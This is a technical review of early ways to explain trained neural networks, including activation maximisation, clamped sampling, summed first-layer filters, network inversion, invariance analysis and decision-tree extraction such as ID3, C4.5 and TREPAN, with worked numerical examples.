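# Early methods for understanding deep networks: activation maximisation, deconvolutional visualisation and decision-tree extraction

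## Neural networks, decision trees and two ways to explain a trained network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program gives good answers on a set of examples. Anyone with a copy of the program can read the weights, but they explain very little about the program's behaviour. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) called this "deeply unsatisfactory" from a scientific standpoint and wrote that it reduced the building of better networks to trial and error.

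Between about 1990 and the mid-2010s, researchers devised two kinds of tool for explaining trained neural networks. One makes pictures of what single elements inside the network respond to. The other builds a decision tree (a flowchart of simple questions) that matches the network's answers as often as possible.

A picture describes one internal part of a network, whereas a tree imitates the behaviour of the whole. A network may have thousands of parts, so even a perfect picture of one does not show how the network arrives at an answer. A tree can imitate the network without resembling anything inside it. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a tree by querying the network. They pointed out that it could also extract a tree from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares new cases with stored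 ones and has no internal units. They judged a tree partly by its fidelity, the percentage of test examples that the tree and the network classify the same way.

### Units, layers and training

The basic element of a network is the unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, write this as

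h_j = F(b_j + Σ_i w_ij x_i)

where the x_i are the inputs, w_ij is the weight on the connection from input i to unit j, b_j is the bias and F is the fixed function. The result, h_j, is the unit's activation for that input. (Some authors use the word for the sum before F.)

Two choices of F matter for what follows. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−a)), maps any sum a to a value between 0 and 1 and flattens out at both ends. The rectified linear function, or ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Both functions are nonlinear. Without a nonlinear F, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

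The units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, which for an image is the brightness values of its pixels, and each later layer receives the activations of the layer before it. The last layer gives the answer, typically one score for each class the network can assign. The layers in between are called hidden layers.

To train a network, researchers first choose a loss, a number that is large when the network's answers on labelled examples are wrong. They then compute the gradient, the list of the loss's rates of change with respect to every weight, and move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Back-propagation computes the gradient efficiently by working backwards from the loss through the layers with the chain rule, so that one backward pass yields all the rates of change. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network this way on 1.3 million photographs,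 going through the set 70 times, which took around 12 days on one graphics card.

With the weights held fixed, a backward pass can also continue down to the pixels. It then gives the rate at which any chosen unit's activation would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. Several of the visual methods depend on this calculation.

### Convolution, feature maps and pooling

In a plain network, each first-layer unit has its own weight for every pixel. A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at each position. The resulting grid of activations, called a feature map, records where in the image the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly.

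The saving in weights is large. Zeiler and Fergus gave their network images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. Each of the 96 filters in its first layer covered 7 by 7 pixels in all three colours, so it had 147 weights. A unit connected to the entire image would need more than a thousand times as many.

Max pooling usually comes next. It divides a feature map into small regions and keeps only the largest activation in each, so a region holding 1, 5, 0 and 2 becomes 5. A pattern can then shift by a pixel or so and often leave the pooled value unchanged, which helps recognition. But pooling discards the position of the maximum, so the deconvnet, a later method that runs a network in reverse, needs a separate record of it.

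As convolution and pooling alternate, a unit's activation depends on a larger and larger patch of the image. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) used a network with five convolutional layers and inputs of 227 by 227 pixels. Units high in the network responded to patches of 195 by 195 pixels.

### How a decision tree grows from data

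A decision tree classifies a case by testing one property at a time. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives a small example trained on simulated credit applications. The first test, called the root, is whether the customer already has a personal loan with the bank. Customers who do are refused credit. Those who don't are also refused if their balance is below 10,354.5. The tree approves the remaining customers if they are older than 26.5 years and refuses the others. Each test is called a split, and each end point, which holds a decision, is called a leaf. Anyone can trace the splits that led to a particular customer's refusal.

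The hard part is choosing the questions. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, described a method called ID3 and illustrated it with 14 Saturday mornings, of which 9 suit some unspecified activity (class P) and 5 do not (class N). The data give four properties of each morning: outlook, temperature, humidity and whether it is windy. ID3 measures how mixed a group of p cases of class P and n cases of class N is by its information content in bits:

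I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) log₂(n/(p+n))

The value is 0 when all cases belong to one class and 1 when the classes are equally common. For the 14 mornings it is 0.940.

Suppose the tree splits on outlook. Five mornings are sunny (2 P, 3 N), four are overcast (all P) and five are rainy (3 P, 2 N). The sunny and rainy groups each have a value of 0.971, and the overcast group has 0. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.694, which is also the figure in Temple University's *Building Classification Models*. The split reduces the value from 0.940 to 0.694, an information gain of 0.246 bits. Splitting on humidity would gain 0.151 bits, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029, so ID3 puts outlook at the root. It then repeats the procedure within each group. The overcast group needs no further split, while humidity separates the two classes on sunny mornings and wind separates them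 on rainy ones. The finished tree has eight nodes, including leaves, and does not use temperature.

ID3 chooses the best question at each step and never revisits that choice, so it may miss a better tree, as Quinlan acknowledged. He preferred simple trees because he thought they were more likely to capture real structure and therefore to classify new cases correctly. His tests on chess positions support at least the claim about new cases. In one test, trees grown from a random fifth of 715 cases correctly classified over 84% of the rest.

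Information gain is biased towards properties with many values. If the data had included the date of each morning, splitting on the date would have produced 14 groups of one case each. That split would have had the maximum possible gain, 0.940, but the tree would have been useless for classifying new mornings. C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, therefore divides the gain by the information content of the split, which grows with the number of groups. For the Saturday mornings, this gain ratio is 0.156 for outlook and 0.247 for the date, so the correction considerably reduces the date's lead but does not remove it in such a small table.

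C4.5 also handles numerical properties. Quinlan explains in *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5* that it sorts the cases by value and considers a threshold midway between each pair of neighbouring values. After growing a tree, it prunes it by replacing branches that contribute little to accuracy with leaves. Pruned trees can still be very large. In Quinlan's experiment on recognising letters, the pruned tree had a size of more than 2,300, which is too large to read as a flowchart, so the claim that trees are easy to understand holds only for small trees.

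### First-layer weights as pictures

The first layer of a network is easy to visualise. Each unit has one weight for each pixel it receives, so its weights, or filter, can be drawn as a grid of the same shape as the image patch, with white for positive weights, black for negative ones and grey for zero. The grid also shows which input pattern the unit responds to most strongly before the function F is applied. At that stage the unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, and among images with the same magnitude (the square root of the sum of squared pixel values), the one that makes this sum largest is proportional to the weights.

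In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) summarise what such pictures usually look like. Networks trained on handwritten digits tend to have stroke detectors in the first layer, while those trained on patches of natural photographs tend to have edge detectors. These edge detectors are often Gabor filters, which are small striped patches with one orientation. Girshick and colleagues describe oriented edges and pairs of opposing colours in the large photograph-trained networks that came later.

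The pictures had practical uses. When Zeiler and Fergus looked at their first-layer filters during training, they saw that a few dominated the rest. They began scaling down any filter that exceeded a fixed size, which they called crucial.

First-layer pictures can still mislead about the network as a whole. Erhan and colleagues trained a Deep Belief Net, which learns one layer at a time without labels, on photograph patches. Its first-layer filters lacked the tidy form they had found in another network, and they wrote that they might have dismissed it as a bad model on this evidence alone. But its second layer contained a mixture of Gabor-like and grating patterns. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports a similar result for a convolutional network without pooling layers, where the usual Gabor filters were missing from the first layer and appeared only in the third.

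Researchers needed to see the deeper layers, but drawing a unit's weights as a grid does not work there. A second-layer unit has weights on the activations of first-layer units. A grid of these weights shows how much each first-layer filter counts, but it does not form a recognisable image.

An obvious repair is to replace each first-layer unit by its picture and add the pictures up, weighted by the second-layer unit's connections. Erhan and colleagues credit Lee and colleagues with a version of this in 2008, which produced corner detectors from networks trained on natural images. The trouble is the bend in F. Let W be the table of first-layer weights, x the image and v the second-layer unit's weights. The unit's summed input is v · sigmoid(Wx), and its gradient with respect to the pixels is

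v · diag(s(1 − s)) · W, where s = sigmoid(Wx)

The outer terms, v and W, give the weighted sum of pictures. The middle term (diag turns a list of numbers into a diagonal matrix) multiplies each first-layer picture by a factor s(1 − s), which is at most a quarter and falls towards zero when the first-layer unit is near either end of its range. These factors depend on the image, so the mixture of first-layer pictures that governs the unit changes from image to image, and there is no single fixed picture to draw. With ReLU the change is more abrupt, because a first-layer unit with a negative sum drops out of the mixture entirely.

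The summed picture remains a fair approximation while the first-layer units stay out of the flat ends of their activation functions, but each further layer adds another set of image-dependent factors. Lee and colleagues also kept only the most strongly connected filters. Erhan and colleagues objected that there was no clear rule for how many to keep and that ignoring the rest could be misleading.

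### Top-activating images

The simplest way around the difficulty is to ignore the weights. A researcher runs a large collection of real images through the network, records the chosen unit's activation for each, and looks at the images with the highest activations, called the unit's top-activating images. The method works at any depth and in any kind of network, and it requires no calculus.

Erhan and colleagues first considered looking at the images that activate a unit most, but they noted several drawbacks. Someone has to decide how many images to keep for each unit and how to combine them. The viewer also has to work out what the images have in common, which is the real goal. Only part of each image may have raised the activation, and it is not easy to tell which part by inspection.

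Later work addressed some of this. Girshick and colleagues treated a single unit as an object detector and ranked about 10 million image regions by its activation, removing overlapping duplicates. They showed the top regions individually instead of averaging them, so that all the different patterns a unit responded to would be visible. Some of the units they displayed responded to people or text, and others to arrays of dots or shiny reflections. Ranking regions rather than whole photographs also narrowed down where in a photograph the pattern lay. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) went further by identifying which regions of a unit's top images had produced the high activation.

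It is harder to work out what a set of strongly activating images has in common. Zeiler and Fergus show nine image patches that strongly activate one feature map in the fifth layer of their network but seem to share almost nothing. Projecting the activations back to pixels revealed that the feature map responded to the grass in the background. A viewer who had only the patches would naturally have studied the objects in the foreground. Hadji and Wildes object more broadly that interpreting such pictures is subjective and usually relies on visual inspection by the people who invented the method.

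Another limit is that the search can return only images that someone has collected. If every dog in the collection stands on grass, the ranking cannot show whether a unit detects dogs or grass. Erhan and colleagues thought the restriction to existing images was unnecessary. Their alternative, activation maximisation, searches the space of all possible images for one that excites the unit most. Hadji and Wildes call methods dataset-centric if they probe a network with real images, and network-centric if they use only the network's parameters.

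### From tables of data to photographs

Tree extraction arose in machine learning and pattern recognition, mostly on small tables in which each row is a case and each column a named property. The four tables on which Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN had between 303 and 20,000 rows and between 13 and 64 columns, covering heart disease, votes in the US Congress and two problems about DNA. Their networks had at most one hidden layer, with no more than 40 units. A tree suits such data because a reader can understand a question about a named column. The visual methods, by contrast, were developed for image networks, where a reader may learn much more from a picture than from a question about one pixel.

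The main dates are these:

- 1986: Quinlan published his full account of ID3. C4.5 followed in 1993.
- 1988: Saito and Nakano described one of the early methods for extracting if-then rules from a trained network. Craven and Shavlik later found that methods of this type typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand.
- Around 1990: the first trees trained to mimic a network appeared, according to Li, Song and colleagues (2022), who surveyed combinations of trees and networks. The same survey credits Craven and Shavlik with the first tree-based algorithm that treats the network purely as a black box.
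- 1996: Craven and Shavlik published TREPAN.
- 1999: Krishnan, Sivakumar and Bhattacharya published *Extracting decision trees from trained neural networks* in the journal *Pattern Recognition*. They used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, to find inputs for the network, and grew a tree from a selection of them.
- 2006: Hinton and colleagues showed how to train networks with many layers by preparing one layer at a time without labels. Researchers now had deep layers to explain.
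- June 2009: Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation, on digits and on photograph patches of 12 by 12 pixels.
- 2012: a convolutional network by Krizhevsky and colleagues won the contest on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, with an error rate of 16.4% against 26.1% for the runner-up. Interest in such networks revived at once.
- November 2013: Zeiler and Fergus applied the deconvnet to ImageNet networks, and Girshick and colleagues published their ranking of image regions.
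- December 2013: *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients to make images of whole classes, along with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a class score in a particular photograph.

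## Activation maximisation: finding the input that excites a unit most

Top-activating images can only come from a collection that somebody has already made. In their June 2009 report, Erhan and colleagues removed this limit by treating the search for an image as an optimisation problem. They held the weights of a trained network fixed and looked for the pixel values that give one chosen unit its highest activation. In symbols, they wanted

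x* = argmax h_ij(θ, x), subject to ||x|| = ρ

Here x is an image written as a list of pixel values, θ stands for all the network's weights and biases, and h_ij(θ, x) is the activation of unit i in layer j when the network receives x. The term argmax means the input at which a quantity is largest. The condition on the right fixes the image's magnitude, ||x||, at a chosen number ρ. x* is the optimised image, which later papers call a feature visualisation.

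Erhan and colleagues defined a unit's activation as the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias, before the sigmoid is applied. The sigmoid always rises when this sum rises, so the same image maximises both the sum and the sigmoid's output. The sum is easier to work with because the sigmoid is almost flat at both ends, where a gradient method would have very little gradient to follow.

Many units would have no best input without the condition on magnitude. If a unit computes a plain weighted sum of the pixels, doubling every pixel value doubles the sum, so the search would continue for ever towards more extreme values.

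### Two units small enough to work by hand

For an image of only two pixels, a unit might add 3 times the first pixel to 4 times the second. If ρ = 1, the candidate images lie on a circle of radius 1. The image (1, 0) gives an activation of 3, and (0, 1) gives 4. The activation is highest at (0.6, 0.8), where it is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

As with any first-layer unit, the best image is proportional to the weights. A weighted sum equals the magnitude of the weights times the magnitude of the image times the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine is largest when the two point in the same direction. The weights (3, 4) have magnitude 5, and dividing them by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8).

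Gradient ascent reaches the same answer step by step. The gradient of this unit's activation with respect to the pixels is (3, 4) everywhere. Starting from (1, 0), a step of 0.1 times the gradient gives (1.3, 0.4). That image has a magnitude of 1.36, so dividing by 1.36 returns it to the circle at about (0.96, 0.29). The activation rises from 3 to 4.04. A second step raises it to 4.56, and further steps approach 5.

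A small network can compute |x₁|, the absolute value of the first pixel, with two first-layer ReLU units, whose weights are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a second-layer unit that adds their activations. On the circle, the second-layer unit has two best inputs, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each giving an activation of 1. Their average is (0, 0), a blank image that gives an activation of 0. In a larger image, a comparable unit might respond to a vertical edge whether the bright side is on the left or the right. The average of the two edges would be uniform grey, which does not activate the unit.

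Each run of gradient ascent finds only one of the two solutions. It ends at (1, 0) if the first pixel starts positive and at (−1, 0) if it starts negative.

### The search procedure

For units deeper in a network no formula gives the answer, and Erhan and colleagues relied on the search. For each unit in the second or third layer they did the following:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.
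2. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, using back-propagation.
3. Move the image a small step in the direction of the gradient.
4. Rescale the image so that its magnitude equals the average magnitude of the images in the dataset, which serves as ρ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation hardly increases any more.

They ran this from nine random starts and kept the image with the highest activation. The procedure needs only a step size and a stopping rule. The same step size worked best for all the units in a layer, so they did not have to tune it for each unit.

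The rescaling controls the overall magnitude of the image but not the individual pixels, so an optimised image can contain values that no real image has, such as a negative brightness. Erhan and colleagues tried keeping the pixels between 0 and 1 for handwritten digits and got worse results. They argued that they were looking for something like a filter, which need not be a possible image. This is reasonable, but it means the picture has to be read like a first-layer filter.

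The nine runs may end at different inputs. If they do, Erhan and colleagues suggested averaging the results, choosing the one with the highest activation, or displaying them all. Averaging is risky because solutions with opposite signs, like the two for the |x₁| unit, can partly cancel. Choosing the best run is safer, but it would show only one of that unit's two solutions.

### Sampling with one unit held on

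Erhan and colleagues compared activation maximisation with two other methods. One of these, which they also proposed, works only on networks that can generate data, such as the Deep Belief Net.

A Deep Belief Net is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, each trained on the activations of the one below. Each machine has a visible layer and a hidden layer, connected by weights that are used in both directions. In the simplest version, every unit is randomly set to on (1) or off (0). Given the visible layer, hidden unit j is on with probability sigmoid(b_j + Σ_i w_ij v_i), where v_i is the state of visible unit i. A formula of the same form gives the probabilities for the visible units given the hidden layer. As Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009) explain in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, the units in one layer are independent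 of each other once the other layer is fixed. A program can therefore sample a whole layer at once and alternate between the two layers, a method called block Gibbs sampling.

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) trained a Deep Belief Net on handwritten digits. Above the pixels it had two layers of 500 units and a top layer of 2,000, which was also connected to ten label units, one for each digit. According to the University of Toronto's *Explanation of the digit movies*, a program generates an image by running Gibbs sampling between the top layer and the layer beneath it, including the label units, and then passing the result down to the pixels. If the program keeps the label unit for 7 on throughout, the images are samples of the class "7".

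Erhan and colleagues did the same with an ordinary hidden unit. They clamped the unit (fixed its state at 1) and let every other unit vary. Starting from a random state, they ran Gibbs sampling and passed a sample down to the pixels every 100 iterations. The samples show the kinds of image associated with the unit being on. Their average, written E[x | h_ij = 1], summarises them in a single image.

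This method has almost nothing to tune except the number of samples. However, Gibbs sampling can get stuck among images of one kind and miss others, and the method does not apply to the many networks that have no procedure for generating images.

Bayes' rule connects the two methods:

p(h = 1 | x) = p(x | h = 1) · p(h = 1) / p(x)

The left side is the probability that the unit is on, given image x. It rises with the unit's activation, so activation maximisation looks for the x that makes it largest. Clamped sampling draws images from p(x | h = 1), the first factor on the right. If this distribution puts all its probability on one image, x⁺, the average of the samples is x⁺. The right side is then zero for every other image, so x⁺ also maximises the unit's activation, and the two methods agree. Erhan and colleagues add that the methods should produce very similar results whenever p(x | h =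 1) is concentrated enough around x⁺ compared with p(x).

When it is not, the division by p(x) makes a great difference. Imagine a network that generates just three images, all of the same magnitude, and a unit that is on a tenth of the time:

| Image | How often the network generates it | How often it appears when the unit is on | Probability that the unit is on, given the image |
|---|---|---|---|
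| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Clamped sampling would produce A half the time and C one time in ten. Activation maximisation would return C, because dividing by p(x) favours images that are rare overall but almost always occur with the unit on. Both answers are valid, since A is the image the network generates most often while the unit is on, and C is the image for which the unit is most likely to be on.

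In their experiments, Erhan and colleagues found that the samples and their averages could look like training examples, whereas optimised images looked more like parts of images. They thought the parts might describe the unit more accurately, since a sample also reflects all the other units that were on.

### Adding up the filters below

The other method, the summed picture, takes a weighted sum of first-layer filters. It comes from *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2* (Lee, Ekanadham and Ng, 2007), which Erhan and colleagues date to 2008. Lee and colleagues wanted to know whether a Deep Belief Net learns anything like the cells in V2, the second stage of visual processing in the brain. They trained a two-layer network on 100,000 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, with a penalty that kept most units off most of the time.

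The penalty helps explain why the pictures were so clear. After training, most of the second-layer weights were very small and only a few were strongly positive or negative. A unit's picture was therefore mainly the sum of a few edge filters, and many showed a continuous contour, a corner or a junction.

Lee and colleagues also had evidence that did not depend on the pictures. They showed the network drawings of two-line angles and recorded how strongly each second-layer unit responded. In the four examples they displayed, the response peaked when the lines of the angle matched the unit's strongest edge filters. About 17% of the units responded most to angles between 60 and 120 degrees, compared with 22% of the V2 cells that earlier researchers had measured in macaques. The figure was 2% in a network trained without the penalty. The summed picture was therefore a good guide to what units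 with so few strong connections responded to.

In a 2009 paper on convolutional Deep Belief Nets, Lee, Grosse and colleagues extended the method by one layer. They trained networks on photographs of single categories, such as faces or cars, and built pictures of the third layer from the pictures of the second. The second layer appeared to contain parts of objects and the third layer more complete objects. They also calculated how well each unit's activation alone separated faces from cars and motorbikes, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average was 0.39 in the first layer, 0.86 in the second and 0.95 in the third. These scores support the claim that higher layers were more specialised, but they cannot confirm what any particular picture appears to show.

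If biases are ignored, one step of activation maximisation by gradient ascent from a blank image gives the summed picture, after rescaling. The gradient of a second-layer unit's activation is the summed picture with each first-layer filter multiplied by s(1 − s), where s is the activation of that filter's unit. For a blank image, every first-layer sum is 0, so every s is one half and every factor is one quarter, which makes the gradient exactly a quarter of the summed picture. Later steps correct the picture for the sigmoid's nonlinearity.

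The correction can be large. Suppose two first-layer units each receive a different pixel with a weight of 1, and the second-layer unit computes 2 · sigmoid(x₁) + sigmoid(x₂). The summed picture makes the first pixel twice as bright as the second. If ρ is small, such as 0.1, this is very close to the best image. If ρ is 10, the summed picture is about (8.9, 4.5), but the best image is about (7.4, 6.8). In the summed picture, the sigmoid for the first pixel is close to its maximum, so the unit gains more from a brighter second pixel. An optimised image therefore depends on ρ as well as on the unit.

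The two images in this example look quite different, but their activations are 2.988 and 2.998. A search that stops when the activation "hardly increases any more" could stop at either. The summed picture fails for the |x₁| unit, because the filters (1, 0) and (−1, 0) cancel and leave a blank image.

### Results on digits and small patches

Erhan and colleagues tested the methods on two sets of images. The first contained 2.5 million greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, made by randomly deforming the digits in a standard collection called MNIST. The second contained 100,000 patches of natural images, 12 by 12 pixels each.

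They trained a Deep Belief Net and a Stacked Denoising Auto-Encoder on each set, both with three hidden layers. An auto-encoder learns to compress its input into a code and to reconstruct the input from that code. The denoising kind receives a damaged copy, here one with randomly chosen pixels overwritten by random extreme values, and has to reconstruct the original. Neither network saw labels while learning the features in the pictures, although the researchers used classification error on the digits to choose settings such as the number of units per layer. They noted that training with labels afterwards led to similar observations.

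The optimised images became more complicated in deeper layers. On digits, some third-layer images looked like pseudo-digits, shapes close to numerals but not quite right. On natural image patches, the patterns in the auto-encoder's second and third layers included corners. This fitted the common expectation that deeper units combine the features of the units below them.

The agreement between restarts surprised the researchers most. The activation of a third-layer unit is a highly irregular function of the pixels and could easily have many separate peaks, yet most of the nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar maximum activations. They concluded that either they had been "consistently lucky" or, for these networks and images, a unit's activation tends to have one dominant peak, in which case a single picture characterises the unit well.

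The agreement of the nine runs is weaker evidence for a single peak than it seems, because their starting images were fairly similar. Each pixel was drawn from between 0 and 1, with a mean of 1/2 and a mean square of 1/3, so the cosine of the angle between two starting images is about (1/4) ÷ (1/3), or 0.75. Images with as many negative pixels as positive ones would have a cosine near 0. For the |x₁| unit, all nine runs would start with a positive first pixel, arrive at (1, 0) and miss the other solution. A stricter test is to search deliberately for different solutions. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* describes a method of this kind, which searches for a batch of images that all excite the unit strongly but differ from each other as much as possible.

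Erhan and colleagues also checked whether each optimised image was specific to its unit, since an image that excited every unit in the layer would be little help in understanding any one of them. They fed each image back into the network and recorded the activations of all the units in a table, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. They then normalised the table to discount units that respond to very many patterns. The largest values lay mostly on the diagonal, which holds each unit's response to its own image.

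This check rules out the possibility that the search produces the same generic pattern for every unit. It does not show that the pattern is what makes the unit respond to real digits, because a unit could respond to its optimised image more than any other unit does and still respond to something else in real images.

### Comparing the pictures and scaling them up

A direct comparison of the three methods used the second layer of the Deep Belief Net trained on digits. The averages from clamped sampling were almost always shaped like digits. For some units the samples fell into two groups, and the average looked like two overlaid digits. The summed pictures seemed to contain only parts of the features found by activation maximisation, which produced sharper images. The three methods often produced pictures with shared features for the same unit, which is some reassurance that none of them was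 pure artefact.

Erhan and colleagues considered the optimised images the most interesting, but they acknowledged that they had no objective measure for comparing the methods. The summed pictures also depended on their judgement, since they used 100 filters per unit because that number looked best. Measuring the activation that each picture produces would not settle the comparison. Activation maximisation would be expected to score highest because it optimises activation, and a higher activation does not make a picture a better explanation.

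The good results also did not extend to slightly larger natural patches of 20 by 20 pixels, where Erhan and colleagues found that the search runs no longer converged on a single best image. Clamped sampling failed too, because the samples varied so much that their average was uninterpretable. Restarts could therefore reveal several peaks even from similar starting points, which lends some weight to the agreement between runs on the smaller patches.

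Erhan and colleagues blamed the complexity of the images. Digits are all drawn in strokes on a plain background, while a 20-by-20 patch of a natural scene can contain many different arrangements of edges and textures. Size alone cannot explain the failure, since the digits had 784 pixels and the failed patches only 400. They thought it was perhaps unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a deep unit as images grew larger, but saw some hope in convolutional networks. Researchers later made optimised images for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet photographs, adding constraints to keep the results recognisable. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that an unconstrained search over the pixels often ends in fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly but means nothing to a human viewer.

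### Earlier work on running networks backwards

The central idea of activation maximisation, following a gradient to change the input while the weights stay fixed, was already 23 years old when Erhan and colleagues described the method as new to the best of their knowledge.

Williams (1986), in *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*, presented inversion as the counterpart of training. A network relates an input, a set of weights and an output, and given any two, one can look for the third. Running the network forwards finds the output, while training finds the weights. Inversion starts from the weights and a desired output and finds an input by back-propagating the error to the input units and adjusting their values.

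Williams tried this on a tiny network that had learned to pronounce seven three-letter words, including "can", "car", "was" and "won". Run backwards, the network had to spell a word from its sounds. The sounds arrived one at a time, and for each one the program typically adjusted the letter units for 50 steps. "Was" and "won" have the same vowel sound, so after two sounds the leading candidate was "wos". When the final z sound arrived, the vowel letter changed to "a". In all such experiments, the correct vowel letter clearly led the alternatives once the network had received the sound that determined it.

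Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, came closer to the later use with a method that adjusts the input to minimise the squared difference between the network's output and a target. They recommended it for examining networks and listed feature detection and reliability tests among its applications. They also warned that the solution is not unique and depends on the starting point, the issue that the nine restarts were meant to probe. In *Re: Network Inversion* (1992), a short history posted to an online discussion group, Linden names Williams's paper as the earliest he had found on the subject. He also lists his and Kindermann's experiments on handwritten digits and on the detection of "minimal microfeatures". Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, give the same order of events and say that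 Linden and Kindermann rediscovered the method independently. By 1995 the method was routine enough for a network simulator from the University of Stuttgart (1995) to offer it as a built-in function.

Inversion and activation maximisation have different goals, since one aims for a given output and the other for the highest possible activation. For a single sigmoid unit the difference nearly disappears. Let a be the unit's sum and h = sigmoid(a) its output, and suppose that the target is 1. The squared error is (1 − h)², and the direction that reduces it fastest is

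2(1 − h) · h(1 − h) · ∇a

where ∇a is the gradient of the sum with respect to the pixels. The factors in front of ∇a are always positive, so inversion moves the image in the same direction as activation maximisation and only the length of the step differs. When a network has several output units, inversion usually sets a target for each, so it may have to raise one output while holding others down.

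Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, later made the connection between network inversion and activation maximisation explicit by using one algorithm for both. The algorithm inverts a network by minimising the distance between the new image's activations and those of a given image, and maximises a unit's activation by minimising its negative. Everything else, including the penalties that keep the image natural-looking, has the same form.

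Fixing the magnitude of the image also has a parallel in the work on inversion. Lu and colleagues pointed out that infinitely many inputs generally produce a given output, and that the older algorithm returns a more or less random one. They proposed choosing the input by a stated criterion, such as closeness to a reference point. For the unit with weights (3, 4), a target of 5 and a blank reference image, every input on the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5 meets the target, and the one closest to blank is (0.6, 0.8), the same image as before. Activation maximisation finds the highest activation for an image of a given magnitude, whereas this form of inversion finds the image of smallest magnitude that produces a given activation.

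The 2009 report cites neither Williams nor Linden and Kindermann, so Erhan and colleagues were probably unaware of this work. Their contribution was to apply the search to individual hidden units in deep networks, fix the magnitude of the image, and test the results with restarts and a specificity check. A 2010 follow-up examined which changes to an optimised image leave the unit's activation nearly the same. Zhu and Cangelosi, who use activation maximisation on current image networks, credit the 2009 report with proposing it first. Mahendran and Vedaldi are more careful, writing that the idea goes back "to at least" that report and that researchers had already applied very similar methods to early neural networks.

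## Finding the changes a unit ignores

An optimised image shows one input that strongly activates a unit, but not how much that input can change before the unit stops responding. For example, a unit that detects a dog's nose only at one exact spot could have the same best input as a unit that detects it anywhere in a patch. Researchers call a change that barely affects the activation an invariance.

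*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* illustrates the problem with two kinds of cell in the primary visual cortex. A simple cell responds to a striped patch with a particular orientation, stripe width and phase (the position of the stripes within the patch). A complex cell is equally selective for orientation and width but responds to every phase. In one model of a complex cell, the activation stays above 80% of its maximum at all phases but is slightly higher at one phase than at the rest. Activation maximisation therefore returns a single striped patch for either cell.

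Restarting the search does not reliably show whether a unit responds strongly to one image or to many. On the model complex cell, four of six runs ended at the single strongest image. So even where Erhan and colleagues' restarts agreed, the unit could have responded almost as well to many other images.

### Slow and fast directions in a quadratic unit

A method for finding invariances already existed when Erhan and colleagues wrote their report. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the analysis and interpretation of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields*, studied units whose response is a quadratic function of the pixels:

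g(x) = ½ xᵀHx + fᵀx + c

Here x is the image, H is a symmetric matrix that weights products of pairs of pixels, f weights individual pixels, and c is a constant. Among images of a fixed magnitude r, the best input x⁺ generally has the form (λI − H)⁻¹f, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a scalar. A program can find λ by repeatedly halving an interval, so the search does not depend on a starting image.

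If f is zero, the best input is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a direction that H stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor.

The unit h = 5x₁² + 4x₂² + x₃² is small enough to work out by hand. Among three-pixel images of magnitude 1, its best input is (1, 0, 0), where h = 5. (The negative image, (−1, 0, 0), does equally well.) Turning the best input through an angle α towards the second pixel gives the image (cos α, sin α, 0), and

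h = 5cos²α + 4sin²α = 5 − sin²α

Turning towards the third pixel gives h = 5 − 4sin²α. After 30 degrees, h has fallen to 4.75 in the x₂ direction and 4.0 in the x₃ direction. After 90 degrees, the values are 4 and 1, so x₂ is the more invariant direction.

The image has to turn because a straight step would change its magnitude. Adding 0.5 to the second pixel gives (1, 0.5, 0), for which h is 6, but only because the image's magnitude has increased. Berkes and Wiskott therefore moved the image along great circles, the straightest possible paths on a sphere.

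They measured invariance by the second derivative of the response along such a path, or how sharply the response curves downwards at the best input. On the unit sphere with f = 0, the second derivative towards eigenvector i is μᵢ − μ₁, where μᵢ is that eigenvector's eigenvalue and μ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. Because the formula for g has a factor of ½, the eigenvalues in the example are 10, 8 and 2. The second derivative is therefore −2 towards x₂ and −8 towards x₃, so near the best input the response falls four times as fast towards x₃.

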